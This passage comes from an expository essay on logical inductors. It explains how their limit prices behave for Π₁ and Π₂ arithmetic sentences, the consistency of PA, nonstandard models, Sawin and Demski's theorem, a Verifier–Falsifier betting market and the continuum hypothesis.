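The limiting probability is therefore 0 if the sentence is false and positive if it is true. Someone who knew the exact limiting probability of Goldbach's conjecture would know whether the conjecture is true and whether PA proves it.

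This partly answers the 2018 objection, because for sentences in this class a limiting probability above 0 means that no counterexample exists. But how far the limit is above 0 adds no information, since a limit of 0.02 shows that a sentence is true just as surely as a limit of 0.90.

A much simpler reasoner could achieve the same thing by assigning every sentence in the class a probability of 1/2, checking one more number for each sentence every day, and lowering the probability to 0 when a number fails. In the limit, its probabilities would also be positive for exactly the true sentences. This works because a search will eventually find a counterexample to every false sentence in the class, so the reasoner doesn't need any skill in judging conjectures before then.

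The pattern is reversed for the negations of these sentences. "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" has a limit price of 1 if it is true and less than 1 if it is false. A positive limit price does not always mean that a sentence is true. If PA is consistent, "PA is inconsistent" is false but still has a positive limit price.

### Why nobody can read the limit off the prices

Suppose a logical inductor assigns a sentence in this class probability 0.02 on day one million. The sentence could be false and its probability still falling to 0, or it could be true and its probability could stay at 0.02 forever. To tell which, we would need to know how long to wait for the probability to fall.

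Suppose a program could supply this information. Given a sentence φ from the class and a margin ε, it would name a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ would stay below ε if φ were false. Anyone could then find out whether φ was true by running two searches side by side:

- The number search checks one number after another for a counterexample to φ.
- The price search looks for a margin ε and a day later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is at least ε.

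If φ is false, the number search eventually finds a counterexample, and the price search never succeeds. If φ is true, the number search never finds a counterexample, but the limit price is above 0, so for a small enough ε the price eventually stays above ε and the price search succeeds. Exactly one of the searches therefore stops, and φ is true if it is the price search and false if it is the number search.

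Applying this method to the sentence "program M never stops" would determine whether any program M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M, so no program can supply the waiting times.

Garrabrant and colleagues state the result for provable sentences, showing that no computable rule can give a day after which the price of every theorem stays above 1 − ε. Their proof also uses two searches, one for a proof of φ and the other for a late day on which the price is still too low. If the theory proves nothing false about the natural numbers, such a rule would also let one solve the halting problem by choosing "M halts" as φ. This is the same argument applied to the negation of "M never stops".

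Waiting an enormous time doesn't help. If someone waited Ack(k,k) days for a sentence k symbols long, where Ack is the Ackermann function from the example about the digits of π, the probability of some false sentence would still be too high by some margin after that day.

### Trusting every finite check but not the general claim

A logical inductor can treat a general claim differently from its individual cases, as it does with the consistency of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to the sentence "PA does not prove a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

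The bound on proof length, f(n), can grow extremely fast. If f(n) is Ack(n,n), no computer could check all the proofs up to that length even for n = 4. But there are only finitely many of them, so a long enough calculation in PA would prove that none ends in a contradiction. The sentences are therefore all theorems, and the list of them is easy to write down, so a logical inductor's prices on them must approach $1. The same holds for any other consistent theory. If standard set theory is consistent, for example, the prices that a logical inductor for PA assigns to the sentences "set theory has no proof of a contradiction of length f(n) or less" also approach $1, for any computable f.

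Garrabrant and colleagues call these results "unimpressive" on their own, since a reasoner could achieve them by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor must also identify inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently computable list of them, the price of "theory n is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1 and the price of "theory n is consistent" approaches $0, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

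This guarantee applies only if every theory on the list is inconsistent. If the list also includes consistent theories and no efficient method can separate the two kinds, the guarantee does not help distinguish them. The calibration theorems may not help either, because they cover only decidable sentences, and PA cannot prove or refute the consistency of some of the consistent theories.

Probabilities about whether programs stop follow the same pattern. On an efficiently computable list of programs that never stop, the probability of "program n stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0, even if PA cannot prove that any of them runs forever. But if PA cannot prove that a particular program runs forever, the probability of "this program stops" converges to a value above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues put these programs in the "don't hold your breath" category.

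The limit price of "PA is consistent" is below $1 because PA cannot prove it. As with other independent sentences, adding a trader with enough money can make the price settle at any chosen value between $0 and $1. One logical inductor could therefore have a limit price of 99 cents for "PA is consistent" and another 1 cent, though both would eventually assign prices near $1 to "PA has no contradiction of this length" for any length a program can compute.

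### Numbers that the theorems cannot rule out

The 1-cent inductor doesn't conflict with anything PA proves. Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not produce a contradiction. Some structure therefore satisfies all these axioms. It contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of them. Every ordinary number passes the check for contradictions, but some nonstandard number fails it because, inside the structure, it counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. That number doesn't correspond to any real, finite proof.

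Every theorem of PA holds in this structure, so the deductive process never supplies evidence against it. A trader might ignore the nonstandard numbers and try to push the price of "PA is consistent" up to $1. Suppose the price settles at 90 cents and the trader buys one share a day. In the worlds where PA is consistent, the trader gains 10 cents a day. But the deductive process never rules out the worlds where PA is inconsistent, and in those the trader has lost $900 after a thousand days. Since these losses have no limit, the trader does not exploit the market, even though it is right about the ordinary numbers.

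The trader also can't avoid the problem by betting only on claims about ordinary numbers, because no formula of PA picks out exactly those numbers. Such a formula would be true of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it was true of n. By PA's principle of induction, it would be true of every number in the structure, including the nonstandard ones.

One reason not to rule out such worlds is that someone may want to know what follows from a new axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on an extra sentence produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Someone who is sure that PA is consistent can therefore condition on "PA is consistent", and the price of that sentence will go to $1. But the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the sentence "the enlarged theory is consistent" again has a limit price below $1.

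Doubt about consistency can also affect an inductor's estimates of its own limit prices. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, considers an algorithm with an extra rule that sets every price to $0 forever if PA turns out to be inconsistent. The rule never takes effect, but it allows PA to prove that the limit prices exist and that the limit price of a simple logical truth is $1 if PA is consistent and $0 otherwise. The inductor's price for the logical truth approaches $1, but if the limit price of "PA is consistent" is 60 cents, its estimate of the logical truth's limit price approaches 60 cents.

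Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor for PA could avoid this mismatch for every sentence. A reader proposed a construction but later found an error in the proof. The same reader argued that the problem doesn't arise for prices on future days that a program can name. In the long run, assuming that PA is consistent should not change the expected values that the paper's inductor assigns to those prices. This fits the theorem about finite proofs, since the inductor learns to assign low probability to a proof of a contradiction within any computable length.

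### Why checking more cases may not bring certainty

People usually become more confident in a conjecture as computers check more cases, but a conjecture can be false even after a very long run of successes. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. The conjecture is false, but the smallest counterexample is n = 906,150,257.

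Even if the conjecture is true, whether the successes should lead to certainty depends on the reasoner's starting beliefs. Let G be the claim that every number passes a check. Since G implies each of its cases, Bayes' rule gives

P(G given that the first N numbers pass) = P(G) / P(the first N numbers pass).

Suppose two reasoners both start by giving G a probability of 0.3, but have different expectations about long runs of successes:

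| Numbers checked | Reasoner A: chance that all pass | A's belief in G afterwards | Reasoner B: chance that all pass | B's belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.501 | 0.60 |
| In the limit | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Reasoner A satisfies the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of a general claim to equal the limit, as N grows, of the probability that its first N cases all hold. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that a reasoner who meets this condition and starts with a positive probability for G can become certain of G in the limit as its cases are confirmed. Reasoner B initially assigns probability 0.2 to worlds where every ordinary number passes but a nonstandard number fails. Checking ordinary numbers can't rule out those worlds,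 so B's probability for G never rises above 60%.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that the Gaifman condition follows if a reasoner assumes that the named numbers are the only numbers. PA cannot express that assumption, and a logical inductor for PA doesn't make it. If every number passes, PA proves each case, so each case has a limit price of $1. Conditioning the limit prices on any number of successful checks therefore does not change them. If G is true but unprovable, its price remains below $1.

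Before the limit, successful checks can affect the probability of G. But if G is true, its cases form an easily generated list of theorems, so the inductor learns to assign each case a high probability before it is checked. If it gave the next case a probability of 99.9% and updated by Bayes' rule, a success would multiply the probability of G by at most 1/0.999, a relative increase of about 0.1%.

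Checking may be more useful as evidence about a family of conjectures. Suppose that, on an efficiently computable list of decidable conjectures, those that pass a million checks usually turn out to be provable. Unbiasedness then keeps a logical inductor from underestimating their probabilities forever. But the reason to raise a conjecture's probability is how other conjectures turned out, so the choice of family matters, as it did for Fermat numbers.

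A computable reasoner can become certain, in the limit, of every true sentence in this class by checking cases. For example, a program could assign each sentence a probability of 1 − 1/n on day n and lower it to 0 if it found a counterexample. Its probabilities would converge to 1 for every true sentence in the class and to 0 for every false one.

A program whose price for "PA is consistent" approaches $1 isn't a logical inductor. Its price for "PA is inconsistent" would have to approach $0 for the limits to be coherent. A trader that bought a share of "PA is inconsistent" each time the price halved could then collect unlimited shares for less than $1 in total. Those shares would never pay anything, but PA's theorems would never rule out the worlds where they do. So a logical inductor over PA can't become certain of a true sentence that PA cannot prove. That is reasonable for a reasoner with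 only PA's theorems to go on, but it is a real drawback for someone who wants to know about the ordinary numbers.

A logical inductor's limit prices cannot match the truth for every sentence of arithmetic. PA can describe the program that computes the prices, so one can construct a sentence L that is true exactly when L's own limit price is not above 50 cents. If every limit price matched the truth, L would be true exactly when it was false. L is more complicated than a claim that every number passes a check. Will Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable reasoner with coherent limits becomes certain of every true claim of that simpler kind, it must come to disbelieve some more complicated truths.

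## Sentences no single calculation could settle: twin primes and the continuum hypothesis

The twin prime conjecture, one of these more complicated claims, is that for every number n there is a pair of twin primes above n. A calculation can confirm this for a single n. For example, 1,019 and 1,021 are a pair above 1,000. But confirming it for any finite number of values does not prove the conjecture. No calculation could refute it either. If the pairs ran out, a computer looking for one beyond the last would search forever, and no one could tell from the search whether the next pair was very far away or didn't exist.

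The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence, meaning it says that for every n there is an m such that n and m pass some mechanical check. A proof that PA can't settle Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, but a similar proof for twin primes would not show whether that conjecture is true. There might be infinitely many twin primes or only finitely many, and PA couldn't prove which. In both cases the limit price would lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a positive limit would not show that the conjecture is true.

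### One true example and one false one

Nobody knows whether PA can settle the twin prime conjecture, but it certainly can't settle some Π₂ sentences, including one about Goodstein sequences. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, using infinite numbers that PA can't fully handle, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove this result. Goodstein's theorem is therefore true and independent of PA, and its limit price is strictly between 0 and 1.

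A false example requires some self-reference. For any logical inductor, one can construct a sentence D that is true exactly when, for every ε > 0 and every day N, D's own price is below ε on some day after N. D is a Π₂ sentence because a program can calculate its price on any day.

Since prices converge, D is true exactly when its limit price is 0. But a logical inductor's limit price is 0 only for sentences that the theory refutes, and PA does not refute true sentences, so D must be false. Its limit price is therefore above 0, which means PA can't refute it. Goodstein's theorem is true and D is false, but both have limit prices strictly between 0 and 1.

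The limit prices of other sentences do determine whether the twin prime conjecture is true. "There are no twin primes above N" is a Π₁ sentence, so its limit price is positive if it is true and 0 if it is false. The twin prime conjecture is therefore true exactly when this limit is 0 for every N. Nobody could use this test, because it requires infinitely many limits and no program can compute how long to wait for any of them.

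If the twin prime conjecture is true but unprovable, "there are no twin primes above N" has a limit price of 0 for every ordinary number N, but "there is a last pair of twin primes" has a positive limit price. All of that probability goes to structures in which the last pair is nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number.

### What the limit price measures

A completion of PA is a consistent extension of PA that settles every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit prices of a logical inductor for PA, like the limiting beliefs under Eisenstat's prior, form a probability distribution over these completions. The limit price of a sentence is the total weight of the completions that include it. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, credit the logician Haim Gaifman with proving this link between coherent probabilities and weighted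 completions in 1964.

These weights have to respect every implication that PA can prove. Let T be the twin prime conjecture, and let R be the claim that infinitely many triples of primes have the form p, p + 2, p + 6, such as 5, 7, 11 and 11, 13, 17. Every such triple contains a pair of twin primes, so R implies T. Suppose that PA settles neither claim and can't prove that T implies R. Two logical inductors might then have these limits:

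| | Inductor A | Inductor B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of completions with both T and R | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight of completions with T but not R | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Weight of completions with neither | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Limit price of T | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Limit price of R | 0.50 | 0.05 |

T costs at least as much as R in both columns. If R settled at 50 cents and T at 40 cents, a trader could buy a share of T and sell a share of R every day. Once the deductive process had listed "R implies T", a share of T would be worth at least as much as a share of R in every open world, so the trader would gain at least 10 cents a day.

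The weights also determine how the price of R changes if someone adopts T as a new axiom. Conditioning on T removes the completions with neither claim, so the price of R rises to 0.50/0.70, or about 71 cents, for inductor A and to 50 cents for inductor B. These prices show how each inductor connects the two claims, but not whether either claim is true, since A and B disagree about both and no theorem of PA will ever correct either inductor.

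### How far the weights depend on the inductor

Adding a rich trader to the paper's algorithm can fix the limit price of one independent sentence at any value strictly between 0 and 1. The same idea works for several sentences at once. For any probability distribution over the completions of PA, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor has limit prices within that margin of the distribution's probabilities for every sentence on the list. In other words, the limits of logical inductors are dense in the set of these distributions under pointwise convergence.

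The proof begins with the combinations of truth values that the theory leaves open for the listed sentences, such as the three in the table. It gives each combination a target price above $0. The targets add up to $1 and are close to the chosen distribution. The extra trader buys a combination when it costs less than its target and sells when it costs more. As with a single sentence, every trade makes money on average when each combination is weighted by its target.

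The algorithm again keeps the trader's gains below about $3 in every combination, which also limits its losses. In a combination with target a, it can lose at most

3 × (1 − a)/a dollars,

which is $57 for a target of 5 cents. This limit on its losses keeps the other traders from making unlimited gains at its expense, so the prices still meet the logical induction criterion. The prices must converge to the targets, since the extra trader would otherwise gain without limit.

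Both columns of the table are therefore possible. For any finite list of independent sentences, some logical inductor assigns, in the limit, a probability above 99% to every true sentence and below 1% to every false one. But nobody could pick out that inductor without already knowing which sentences were true.

No inductor comes close to doing this for the whole of arithmetic. Exactly one completion of PA is true of the ordinary numbers, and every logical inductor gives it a weight of 0. To see why, suppose its weight were 0.001. Conditioning on one true sentence after another would remove the other completions, and the total weight left would fall towards 0.001. Once that total fell below 0.002, the true completion would have more than half of it.

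Given that finite list of truths, the limiting conditional probability would then be above 1/2 for every true sentence and below 1/2 for every false one. A program could use each day's prices to guess whether any given sentence is true, and its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. PA can describe such a program, so it could define truth for its own sentences, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible in the 1930s.

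In *Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant asked a related question: for any two universal inductors, is there a constant ε above 0 such that the limit probability one gives to a finite string of digits is always more than ε times the probability the other gives it? If there is, ε bounds how far that pair can disagree, but it would have to depend on the pair. The limits are dense, so one inductor can give a sentence a probability of 90% and another one in a billion.

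### Why averaging does not remove the arbitrariness

One could average the prices from inductors A and B and price T at 40 cents. The average of two coherent sets of limit prices is always coherent, but averaging the daily prices of two logical inductors may not produce a logical inductor. Garrabrant gave a counterexample in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, answering a question from Sam Eisenstat.

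The counterexample uses decidable sentences. For any logical inductor, let φₙ be the sentence "this inductor's price for φₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The inductor's own prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, because a trader could profit from any lasting difference. A second logical inductor can give its traders enough time to calculate the first one's prices and so work out whether each φₙ is true. Its prices therefore approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

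| | First inductor | Second inductor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| φₙ true | about $0.50 | about $1 | about $0.75 |
| φₙ false | about $0.50 | about $0 | about $0.25 |

In the averaged market, a trader can buy whenever the price is near 75 cents and sell whenever it is near 25 cents. Each trade eventually proves right and earns about 25 cents per sentence. The trader waits for one sentence to settle before trading on the next, so its possible losses stay small while its profits grow without limit.

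A different problem with averaging limit prices is that some of the averages can't be the limit of any logical inductor. A commenter on the post, crediting a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis, pointed out that there are only countably many logical inductors, since each one is a program, but uncountably many ways to weight an average of two different limits. The commenter left open whether an average with simple weights, such as half and half, is always the limit of some logical inductor.

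Even where averaging works, it does not help find the truth about T. The 40-cent average depends on the choice of A and B.

### A reasoner that believes every true Π₁ sentence

Logical inductors for PA stay uncertain about some true Π₁ sentences, such as "PA is consistent". In work from a July 2013 workshop, Sawin and Demski showed that no computable reasoner can become certain of all true Π₁ sentences and still stay uncertain about Π₂ sentences, which include the twin prime conjecture. Their abstract, in *New report* (2014) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short, true Π₂ sentences.

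Suppose a program gives every sentence a probability each day, these probabilities converge to coherent limits, and the limit is 1 for every true Π₁ sentence. Then, by the theorem, for any positive number, some true Π₂ sentence has a limit below that number.

One way to prove this is to show first that such a reasoner's probability for every false Π₂ sentence converges to 0. If there were no twin primes above some number N, then "there are no twin primes above N" would be a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability would converge to 1. That sentence implies that the twin prime conjecture is false, so by coherence the conjecture's probability would converge to 0. The same argument works for any false Π₂ sentence.

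We can construct a sentence D for this reasoner that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for D keeps dropping below every positive margin. If D were false, its probability would converge to 0, as it does for every false Π₂ sentence. But that would make D true. So D is a true Π₂ sentence, and the reasoner's probability for it converges to 0. A logical inductor avoids this mistake, since its version of D is false and its probability for that sentence converges to a positive number. It avoids the mistake only because it never becomes certain of some true Π₁ sentences.

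The Gaifman condition ties the probability of a general claim to the probabilities of its cases. It conflicts with giving every consistent sentence a positive probability, so an older proposal, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, combines it with a weaker rule against dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's theorem as showing that no program can approximate the probabilities this proposal calls for, even in the limit.

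### Betting on a game

In a logical inductor, a share of an independent sentence never pays out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a different market in which bets on such sentences can end in a calculation. They object that logical induction depends on a chosen theory and doesn't explain why anyone should trust it. They would prefer a theory to gain credibility by helping traders make money. They also object that logical induction makes no use of the structure of "for every" and "there is" in a sentence.

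Paying traders according to what is true of the numbers checked so far can make a market treat a false claim as true. For example, there is no largest number, but if we look only at the numbers up to 100, the largest is 100. The same happens at every later stage, so the market would always treat the claim that there is a largest number as true.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can approach $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one among sentences with up to four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". The problem already arises with two layers. Let E be a sentence that is true exactly when, after every day N, there is a later day on which the payment for E is below 50 cents. Then the payment for E can't approach $1 if E is true, or $0 if E is false.

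Their alternative adapts a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of logical sentences. A Verifier tries to show that the sentence is true, and a Falsifier that it is false. The Falsifier picks a finite set of numbers to test at each "for every", and the Verifier picks a finite set of candidates at each "there is". When no choices are left, a calculation determines who wins $1. The price of the sentence is what traders will pay to play as Verifier.

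For twin primes, the Falsifier might pick 1,000, and the Verifier could win by answering 1,019. If the conjecture is false, the Falsifier can win by naming any number beyond the last pair. If it is true, the Verifier always has a winning answer and may be able to find it quickly. Near 10^1000, about one number in 4 million begins a twin prime pair, by the usual estimate, and a computer can search that many numbers. The price of this game could therefore depend on how the twin primes actually behave, even if PA can't settle the conjecture.

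The game also treats the consistency of PA differently from a logical inductor. A Falsifier who bets against "PA is consistent" has to name an ordinary number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and there is none. Nobody can play a nonstandard number instead. A trader who bets on consistency can therefore collect money in the game. In a logical inductor, the same trader's possible losses keep growing, because PA never rules out the worlds where the bet loses.

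But a sentence can be true even if no program can always win the game as its Verifier. Consider the claim that for every program M there is a number k such that M either stops within k steps or never stops. This is true, and PA can prove it. If M stops, let k be the step at which it does; otherwise any k will do. To win the game, the Verifier has to name a suitable k for whatever program the Falsifier picks. If M stops after step k, the Falsifier can win by naming the step at which it stops. No program playing as Verifier can win every time, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem.

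The price in this game could therefore stay below $1 for a theorem whose price in every logical inductor eventually gets close to $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders in their market don't have the usual incentive to bid up to the probability they give a sentence. They connect its prices to constructivism, a philosophy of mathematics in which proving that something exists requires a way to construct it. A game price depends on calculations with ordinary numbers, which gives it more content in one respect than a logical inductor's limit price, but it measures both whether the sentence is true and how well traders can find examples.

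### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis, which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878, is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. PA can't express it, so the relevant theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC can't refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

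*What are Universal Inductors again* notes that logical induction works for ZFC just as it does for PA. If ZFC is consistent, the limiting probability of the continuum hypothesis is strictly between 0 and 1, and different inductors can converge to very different probabilities.

The inductor's limiting probabilities for other proposed axioms constrain its limiting probability for the continuum hypothesis. Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which allows only sets that can be built up in a certain orderly way, implies the hypothesis. The proper forcing axiom, which requires many more sets, implies that the hypothesis is false. If the limiting probabilities of these two axioms are 10% and 25%, that of the continuum hypothesis must be between 10% and 75%. It therefore partly reflects the probabilities the inductor assigns to rival accounts of which sets exist.

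Calculation can't help choose between the continuum hypothesis and its negation, because adding either one to ZFC yields no new theorems about the natural numbers. The betting game can't help either, because the hypothesis concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, and the players can name only natural numbers.

A logical inductor might treat the continuum hypothesis as evidence about arithmetic, even though adding the hypothesis to ZFC can't help to prove anything about primes. If ZFC can't settle the twin prime conjecture, then some logical inductor for ZFC has limiting probabilities close to 50% for both the conjecture and the continuum hypothesis, but gives the conjecture a probability of about 90% if the continuum hypothesis holds and 10% if it doesn't. Adopting the continuum hypothesis as an axiom would then raise the probability of the twin prime conjecture from about 50% to about 90%.

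The twin prime conjecture is at least either true or false of the ordinary numbers, so a probability for it can be more or less accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. Gödel thought it does and expected new axioms to show that it is false. If he was right, a limiting probability of 0.3 is too high, and conditioning on the right axioms would bring it down to 0. Solomon Feferman argued that the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is too vague for the question to have a definite answer. Joel David Hamkins holds that the hypothesis is true in some universes of sets and false in others, and that knowing how it varies between them already answers the question. If either Feferman or Hamkins is right, the hypothesis has no single truth value, so 0.3 is no more accurate than 0.7.
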